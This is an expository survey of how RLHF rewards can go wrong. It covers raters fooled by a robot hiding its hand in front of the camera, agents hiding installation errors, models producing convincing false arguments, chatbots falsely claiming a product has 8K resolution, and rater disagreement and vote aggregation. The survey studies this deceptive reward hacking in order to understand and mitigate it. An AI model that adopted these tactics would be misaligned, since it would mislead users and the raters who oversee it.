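Judging outputs after they are produced is useful because people can often recognise a good result without being able to define it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. One of the researchers watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip backwards, land upright and repeat.

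The team also tried writing the reward by hand. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they spent two hours on a formula that rewarded backward rotation, with extra credit for height and some other features of the movement. The robot trained on it learned to flip, but much less elegantly. The formula took longer than the human feedback and missed the elegance that people could see at once. No one had defined elegance, so the researchers judged it by eye too.

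Raters can also reward partial progress that a programmed score doesn't. In the driving game Enduro, the agent has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by trying actions at random. Raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score. Raters can also penalise unforeseen faults, such as the racing boat's circling.

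Raters' judgements depend on what they can see. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because a person watching a video can't see torque.

In the same project, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it fooled the raters by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI could fix the problem only after someone noticed that the grasp was fake. It then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

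### Why ratings go out of date

DeepMind (2017), whose researchers worked on the method with OpenAI, wrote that it removes the need to specify a goal in advance. The raters don't have to specify one, but the policy trains against a reward model, which applies their past judgements to new outputs. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. When the policy does something unlike anything the raters have seen, the reward model still scores it, in effect using a criterion fixed beforehand.

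To test what happens without fresh ratings, Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models only on comparisons gathered at the start of training. The resulting agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early comparisons had covered only part of what mattered in the game. Human error can't explain the failure, because the comparisons came from the game's real score.

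In their main experiments, the researchers kept collecting comparisons throughout training, but about half as often once training had run for twice as long. New comparisons let raters penalise a trick soon after it appears, but only if they recognise it as a trick. If raters had kept mistaking the fake grasp for a real one, more comparisons would have reinforced it.

### Paying for a good impression

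Employers also choose between fixed measures and a supervisor's judgement. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy note that objective measures are seldom perfect, so bonuses tied to them distort what employees do. A supervisor's assessment can reduce the distortion, for example by taking account of how a salesperson treated customers. But a court can't verify that assessment, so the employer could refuse to pay an earned bonus. The promise of a bonus is credible only if breaking it would cost the employer more in future dealings than it saves.

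Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that combining a pay formula with a supervisor's judgement can work in cases where neither would work alone. This supports combining learned rewards with programmed tests, as many developers now do. The paper also shows that a good enough formula can make an employer's informal promise to reward good work worthless, because an employer who breaks the promise can fall back on the formula. This result doesn't carry over to RLHF, where the training algorithm applies the reward automatically and nobody can withhold it.

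Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) is closer to the problem with raters. In it, a manager pays a worker to find something out but has no objective way to check the answer, so compares it with their own opinion. If the worker doesn't know that opinion, the best way to match it is to research carefully and report honestly, because both people are estimating the same truth. Once the worker has some idea of what the manager thinks, the worker has an incentive to shade the report towards that opinion.

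For example, suppose a worker's research suggests that a product will sell 100,000 units, and the worker hears a rumour that the manager expects 40,000. Assume that the research, the manager's opinion and the rumour each add an independent error of the same typical size, and that nobody knows anything else about sales. The manager's opinion is some evidence about sales, so an honest worker would give the rumour a third of the weight and report 80,000. A worker paid to match the manager would give it two thirds of the weight and report 60,000. Prendergast concludes that stronger incentives to do the research also strengthen the incentive to conform.

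A user who states a belief and then rates the answer is like the manager in Prendergast's model, whose opinion the worker has some idea of. This helps to explain the sycophancy found in preference data. Unlike the worker, though, a policy doesn't have to work out what will please anyone.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also form their opinions without seeing everything the AI system did. A ChatGPT user can rate an answer, for instance, without seeing the websites that the model consulted. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF rewards in such cases. Let $s$ be the full sequence of events, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part the rater sees. The rater thinks that various sequences $s'$ could have produced what they saw, and gives each one a probability $B(s'\mid O(s))$. The value the rater sees in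 $s$ is then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

If raters choose between sequences according to these values, with the standard Bradley-Terry noise, then RLHF with unlimited data learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Training therefore favours a policy whose work looks good to raters. Real people don't calculate like this, and Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic because they expect real ratings to cause problems at least as bad.

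"When Your AIs Deceive You" identifies two ways that feedback can fail when raters see only part of what a policy does. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better to raters than the truly best policy would, and they overestimate it by more on average. The policy doesn't have to intend anything, but it must systematically create false beliefs because they raise its reward. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the policy by less than they would the best one, but its true value is lower because it has spent effort or resources on making a good impression. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

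Suppose that the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and that the truly best one doesn't look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the first must then show at least one of these failures. The proof can be short. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value, and $\bar E^{+}$ and $\bar E^{-}$ the average amounts by which raters overestimate and underestimate it. For every policy,

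$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-}.$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, which means that the trained policy leads to more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

The main example is an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. After installing a graphics driver, the agent can skip CUDA, a package that runs programs on graphics cards, try to install it normally, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but if the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had skipped CUDA.

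An example with invented numbers illustrates how the rater's beliefs affect the outcome. Suppose success is worth 4, a logged failure −3, a hidden failure −5 and skipping 0, and half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater suspects a hidden failure with some probability and otherwise assumes the agent skipped CUDA.

| Agent's choice | True average value | Apparent value at 20% suspicion | Apparent value at 80% suspicion |
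|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Install, errors logged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

When the rater's suspicion is 20%, training favours hiding errors, the worst of the three choices. Honest logging looks best only when suspicion exceeds 60%. The rater's suspicion may have been reasonable at first, but once the policy always hides errors, there is a failure behind every log that doesn't mention CUDA. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if raters knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider that condition unrealistic.

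More suspicion from the rater prevents deceptive inflation in the first example and in a second, but in the second it causes overjustification. There, the agent's task is to install NumPy, a package for numerical work, which by default logs no message when it succeeds. The agent can also produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater trusts a silent log enough, standard RLHF leads the agent to skip the installation, because skipping always leaves the log silent, while a default installation may log a failure. If the rater instead suspects that a silent log means a skipped job, training favours the long log.

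### Modelling what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could correct for it when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the installation examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three versions, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the policy still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings give only the average value of the two cases, and even a perfect model of the rater can't recover the value of each.

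Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that people don't form probabilities over whole sequences of events. In their model, raters think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A rating adds up the values of the features the rater *believes* are present, while the true value adds up those that *are* present. If a developer knows that the rater mistook a hand held in front of the camera for a grasp, the developer can treat the rater's praise as evidence that grasping is good and credit only real grasps.

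For this to work in general, raters need to recognise each kind of fault at least some of the time. If raters never believe a kind of fault has happened, no correction can recover how bad it is.

Lang and Forré also sketch a practical method. The simplest version trains the reward model only on what raters saw, such as the log, and then uses it to score the full record of what the agent did. This suits cases where raters can't see the missing information. When raters see everything but don't understand it, the reward model has to interpret the material as they did, including their mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a model to think like a typical evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They present these ideas as preliminary and don't test them.

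### Raters' errors before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how RLHF affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

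The researchers trained the question-answering model once on ratings of similar arguments and once on general preferences from Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

| Training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after RLHF |
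|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, raters approved more outputs after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate. With the first reward, raters did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the question-answering model's false arguments had become more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programs had become harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Raters spent about as long on each output as before, or slightly longer, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

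Later work casts serious doubt on whether ordinary RLHF caused these changes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They found, for example, that some inputs were cut short before reaching the models, including about 35% of the prompts in the programming experiment. They add that a limit of 384 tokens on each answer in that experiment may have encouraged dense code that people struggled to read.

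When the critics corrected one of the experiments and used a newer base model, the reward hacking disappeared and training raised accuracy to more than 70%. They re-ran only that experiment, and they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original study still shows that people approve many wrong answers under time pressure, but it is weak evidence that standard RLHF increases the number they approve.

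### Waiting for the outcome

The shopper buying a television could catch a false claim about its resolution once it arrived. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting ratings only after raters have seen an answer's consequences. A model simulates these consequences, so the method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They compare two ways to value a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when it ends, $w$ the true state of the world, and $U(w,z)$ the utility the user can expect if the world is $w$ and they act on $z$. The *foresight value* averages over what the user now believes about the world, and the *hindsight value* averages over what a separate world model predicts:

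$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(w,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_W}\big[U(w,z)\big].$$

The conversation affects both values, because it affects what the user does next. But it also changes the belief $b$ that the foresight value depends on, so a chatbot can raise that value by making the user too optimistic. The distribution $P_W$ is independent of what the chatbot told the user, so false optimism doesn't raise the hindsight value.

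The main experiment is a shopping task. A customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features, and has one absolute requirement. The chatbot can see the product data and the customer has to ask about them. The customer's utility is:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid.

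In one case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. One set with 8K cost \$1,438, and buying it scores 1. Another cost \$1,860, and buying it scores 0.77. The data for a third, at \$1,010, didn't specify the resolution, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that this set had 8K and was the best value, and the customer chose it. If the customer is 90% sure that the set has 8K, the foresight value of the purchase is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. The hindsight value is −1 if the set turns out not to have 8K.

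A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the ratings during training instead of people. It played the customer, chose what to buy, simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller chatbots. With *partial hindsight*, the model was told whether the chosen product met the customer's requirement before it rated the service. With *oracle hindsight*, it was given full information about the outcome.

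As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. For the Llama-2-7B chatbot trained with PPO, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. Because only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought a product that didn't meet their requirement. On average, customers would have done better buying nothing. Training with partial hindsight led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (0.18). Tests on restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern.

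Training on immediate ratings also made a Llama-3-8B chatbot less reliable outside shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up information, it scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement and questioned one of the chatbots. Participants rated the service immediately after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

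| Result for human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the second. Among people who used the first chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. This is good evidence that people are misled in much the same way as the simulated customers. But the participants had assigned requirements, chose among ready-made replies, and weren't spending their own money. People making a real purchase might check more carefully.

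### Whether simulated outcomes are enough

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight removes the incentive to mislead even if the outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world. In one test, the chatbot's base model replaced the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator of outcomes. Average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings, so a rather inaccurate simulator was enough for this task.

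The theoretical argument correctly shows that a false claim about a television can't change the simulated television if the simulator ignores what the chatbot told the customer. But this independence doesn't make the simulation accurate. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain supplement cures insomnia, the raters will see a simulated user who sleeps well, and training will reward the chatbot for recommending the supplement. The policy can exploit the simulator's fixed mistakes just as it exploits those of a reward model.

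Shopping is also an easy case, because the outcome depends mostly on facts already in the product data. No such data could let a simulator predict whether a user will be happier a year after leaving a job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect, and suggest more adaptive simulations for such cases.

They also checked how well the simulated customers stood in for people. In ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model always preferred the same shop as the majority, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but a true agreement rate as low as about 74% could plausibly produce the same result. Agreement with the majority is also weak evidence of how well the model represents customers who differ from it.

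Feedback given with partial hindsight can still reward a chatbot for withholding information, because people usually see what follows from the choice they made and not from the ones they rejected. In one failure reported in the paper, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at \$950 and \$770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the \$950 one did. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81, and the racks were adjustable. This outcome would teach the customer nothing about the cheaper dishwasher. The same problem applies to advice not to buy, since non-buyers in the human study received no new information before their second rating.

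### Delay, cost and luck

Observing real outcomes would avoid a simulator's mistakes, but it takes time. Liang and colleagues prove that as the observation period grows, a rater's choices approach those of someone who sees every consequence. How long the period must be depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight of each future step relative to the one before. If each step could be worth the same amount before discounting, a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the total value lies beyond the first $N$ steps after the conversation. Observing 50 steps therefore misses about 0.5% of the value when $\gamma=0.9$ and about 60% when $\gamma=0.99$. Hindsight helps most when the important consequences arrive early, as with a television, and least with advice about pensions or careers.

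Delay also makes it harder to keep ratings up to date. If raters need six months to learn how some advice turned out, they will be rating a policy that the developer may since have retrained several times. Developers would have to choose between current ratings based on predictions and well-informed ratings of old behaviour.

Collecting real outcomes also takes more work, because someone has to follow up with users, and it would be unethical to let people act on bad medical or financial advice in order to rate it. These problems are a large part of why simulation is appealing. Liang and colleagues needed more than two days of computing to generate a complete set of comparisons.

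Luck is a problem even when outcomes arrive quickly and take no effort to observe. Suppose one treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 50%, and raters compare the outcomes of one patient on each, choosing at random if the outcomes match. They will prefer the better treatment only 55% of the time, and reliably distinguishing that from an even split would take nearly 400 comparisons. A rater who knew the success rates could pick the better treatment every time without seeing any outcomes.

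More comparisons will eventually average out this kind of noise, but they won't correct a preference for gambles. Suppose one piece of financial advice gains 1 unit 98% of the time and loses 100 units otherwise, while another always gains half a unit. The risky advice loses about 1 unit on average but has the better outcome in 98% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model would score it 3.89 higher, and more data would only make that score more certain. Raters who see only one real outcome will usually reward the gamble, even though a careful reader might have rejected the advice when the chatbot gave it. A simulator can reduce this problem by generating many outcomes for each piece of advice and showing raters the whole range.

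## When raters disagree

Raters sometimes reach opposite verdicts even when they read the same responses with the same information. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found opposite verdicts on 39% of the response pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. A reward model has to turn these verdicts into one score per response, and how meaningful that score is depends on why the raters disagreed.

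### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. Some of the 40% may have made an error, such as missing a false date or clicking the wrong button.

Raters may also disagree because they understood the task differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it prints the database's command line and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

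Raters who agree about the task may still value different things. A model asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift wrote one response of 356 words and another of 53, and people differ over which they would rather read. They also differ over whether the model should answer at all when asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

Finally, a rater may have no settled preference. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a *non-attitude*. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

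These four sources of disagreement look the same in a record of the votes, but they need different remedies. More ratings will average out independent errors, and clearer instructions can settle an ambiguous task. Neither will reconcile people who want different things. When raters have no preference, more ratings only give a more precise measure of whatever influenced their choices.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

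The 39% comes from MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. The 24% comes from HelpSteer2, a set of 12,000 pairs in which three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair only if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one felt strongly. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2.

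Raters routinely disagree in other datasets too. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that a fourth rater matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The measures differ too much to rank the datasets by agreement.

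Zhang and colleagues read divergent pairs by hand and labelled each with one or more reasons for the disagreement. The table gives the main reasons.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
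| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

On these figures, most disagreement is about style, and much less is about moral values. Errors matter in a minority of cases, and some of these are errors by the model that raters noticed or weighed differently. So although raters favour longer responses on average, as reported earlier, they disagree a good deal about length.

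The researchers inferred the labels from the text, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so it is easy to attribute any disagreement to length. Zhang and colleagues also left out pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference, where non-attitudes would tend to be most common. Their study is good evidence that carelessness isn't the main source of disagreement, but weaker evidence about how much of the rest comes from taste and how much from having no preference.

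Raters may also disagree because more than one answer is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of picking the best. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Of the 107 prompts, each judged by three people, 85 (79%) had at least two responses that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner discards answers that are valid from another cultural or historical point of view.

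The 79% figure doesn't support that much. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and if each verdict had been an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, so the evidence for distinct points of view has to come from the reasons they wrote down. The study also didn't train a reward model, but it does suggest that when raters have to choose between two answers they find acceptable, a split vote may reveal very little about their values.

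### Raters who disagree with themselves

Asking the same person twice can reveal an unsettled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They paired very similar items that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

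In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were, but that count includes pairs whose prompts actually differed in harmfulness. Where the prompts meant the same thing, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person scored two wordings of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first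 time and evasive the second.

The 57% is a share of cases chosen because their scores conflicted, so it doesn't mean most ratings are non-attitudes. About 80% of the near-repeats in PRISM stayed within 15 points. Most of these scores seem to reflect something fairly stable, though a substantial minority don't seem to. Ghafouri and colleagues say clear differences in quality probably produce real preferences, and that the problem is worst with value-laden questions.

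Repeating a question also can't reveal a misunderstanding that a rater holds consistently. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give steady scores, and so will someone who always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Averaging their scores combines answers to different questions. No study here separates all four sources of disagreement on the same data, which would take repeated ratings along with interviews or written reasons.

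### Question format and working conditions

Developers can ask raters to score each response separately or to choose between two. Bansal and colleagues compared these formats on 500 pairs of responses that people had judged both ways. When they converted the scores into choices, the two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs. The formats favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of all pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a preference.

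Some of this disagreement would occur even if the format made no difference, because people also disagree within a single format. The two formats agree 63.1% of the time if ties get half credit, as they did when Bansal and colleagues compared raters. A single rater matched the majority 62.7% of the time. So changing the format seems to change the answer about as much as asking a different person.

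The feedback format had some effect on which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on a model judge's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing between responses, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the model trained on scores. A developer who uses the same format to collect feedback and to evaluate the system may therefore overestimate the improvement.

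Working conditions may also influence ratings, though this is more speculative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress during the work could shift raters' preferences, for instance towards replies that offer immediate emotional validation. They offer predictions and an audit plan but report no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot replies.

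Their statistical argument holds whether or not the effect exists. Suppose rested raters split evenly between a comforting reply and a brisk one, 60% of strained raters choose the comforting one, and half of the ratings come from strained raters. The pooled split is then 55/45 in favor of the comforting reply. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions makes the 55% more precise but doesn't move it back to 50%. Raters in the same state also tend to agree, so a check based on agreement wouldn't catch the problem.

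### The voting rule inside a reward model

Standard reward modelling pools everyone's choices without recording who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when the data omit something that affects the choices, such as the rater's identity, the fitted rewards rank responses by *Borda count*. This voting rule adds up how often each option beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses sampled equally often.

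The reason is that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ preferred to }b).$$

The left side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so a response with more total wins must have a higher reward, regardless of which responses it beat.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards, with A's reward set to zero.

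| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to B, and if raters had compared only those two, A's reward would be 0.20 higher than B's. When the comparisons include C, B's reward is 0.53 higher than A's, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model then predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, although only 45% do. If the base policy gave A and B equal probability, training at a pressure of $\lambda=10$ would make A about 7 times as likely as B with the first set of rewards, and B about 200 times as likely as A with the second.

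A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to select such an option. B could still be a sensible compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. But a developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to pooled ratings has chosen that compromise, perhaps without knowing it.

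The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects, even if the raters' opinions stay the same. If A and B are compared with C equally often, B ranks above A only if comparisons involving C make up more than about 31% of the total.

Real preference data fits the theorem only loosely. Raters usually compare a few responses to each prompt, and the reward model has to generalise to all the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also relays Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has fixed candidates, whereas an RLHF policy can produce an enormous range of outputs and changes as developers collect data. In practice, then, a reward model may not rank responses exactly by Borda count, though it still has to combine the votes somehow.

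Pooling raters' judgments does little harm when they disagree only because of error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the differences among raters are well-behaved random noise with the same spread for every response, the pooled rewards rank responses by their average value to raters. The pooled ranking can differ from a ranking by average value when raters disagree more about some responses than others, as they do when they have different needs.

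### Strong preferences and small groups

Each comparison counts as one vote, no matter how much the rater cares about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Its developer asks users whether they like its answers. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, but the low-income users need to know about it.

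As an invented example, suppose that 80% of users are high-income and that each of them loses 1 unit of value when the grant is mentioned, while each low-income student gains 20. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 units on average. But 80% of the votes favor leaving it out, so the reward for leaving it out is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The reward gap would be the same if each low-income student gained 2,000 units.

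Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such pooled comparisons can always recover the average value, even with unlimited data. Asking people how much they care would supply some of the missing information, but it could also give people with extreme views too much influence, which the researchers warn might be dangerous.

Optimisation then disadvantages the minority more than the vote did, since strong optimisation can turn even a 55/45 split into nearly uniform behaviour. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote should give divisive pairs a smaller reward gap than pairs raters agree on. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs their models hadn't seen. For HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average scores gave a mean gap of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when most called a tie. When the researchers used small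 gaps to identify strongly divisive pairs, standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on all the individual votes.

### The incentive to serve the pooled rater

A reward model trained on pooled ratings has no information about who gave each rating, so the policy gets the highest reward by giving the answer that scores best across all raters. Someone whose needs differ from the pool's gets that same answer unless the prompt shows the difference. For example, a low-income student who mentions money may be told about a grant, but a student who doesn't know that grants exist has little reason to mention money.

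B beat A because everyone preferred B to a poor alternative, even though more people liked A best. Pooling may therefore encourage answers that few people object to over answers that many people love. This is an inference from the voting rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't measure whether chatbots become blander as a result.

A policy could serve different users better by asking what they want, but evaluation can discourage this. Zhang and colleagues used a trained model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on a model judge. Six of these prompts were ambiguous and led one of the compared systems to ask for clarification. That system lost five of the six comparisons. In 21 other cases, one system complied and another refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. The numbers are small and the judge was a model, but the results fit the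 earlier finding that HH-RLHF raters preferred direct advice to clarifying questions.

Raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, the 55% who like A best could make it win by claiming to prefer C to B. B's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, leaving A first with 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this from existing results about Borda count and treat it as a vulnerability of RLHF. A paid rater who sees isolated pairs probably has neither the knowledge nor the motive to vote this way. An organised group using the feedback buttons of a public chatbot seems more plausible.

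### Reward models that predict a range

One approach is to have the reward model predict the distribution of raters' opinions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call *distributional preference learning*. One version of the model outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and another assigns probabilities to a series of possible scores. A response that everybody finds mediocre can then have the same mean as one that people either love or hate, but a smaller spread.

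They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, which combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

| Reward model | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
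| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (series of scores), average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (series of scores), pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, so a response does badly if it would score very low on either criterion. This rule made the model safer. It requires predicting the spread of scores, but that prediction was not enough by itself, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one without the rule. On ordinary questions of taste, the same rule would let whoever disliked an answer most almost veto it.

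Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using ties and the strength of each preference. They measured how well a model detects strongly divisive pairs by the chance that it ranks a random divisive pair above a random other pair, which is 0.50 for guessing. Their mean-and-variance model reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a version that predicts the distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models predicted raters' choices about as accurately as standard models did, but they are still far from reliable at detecting divisive pairs.

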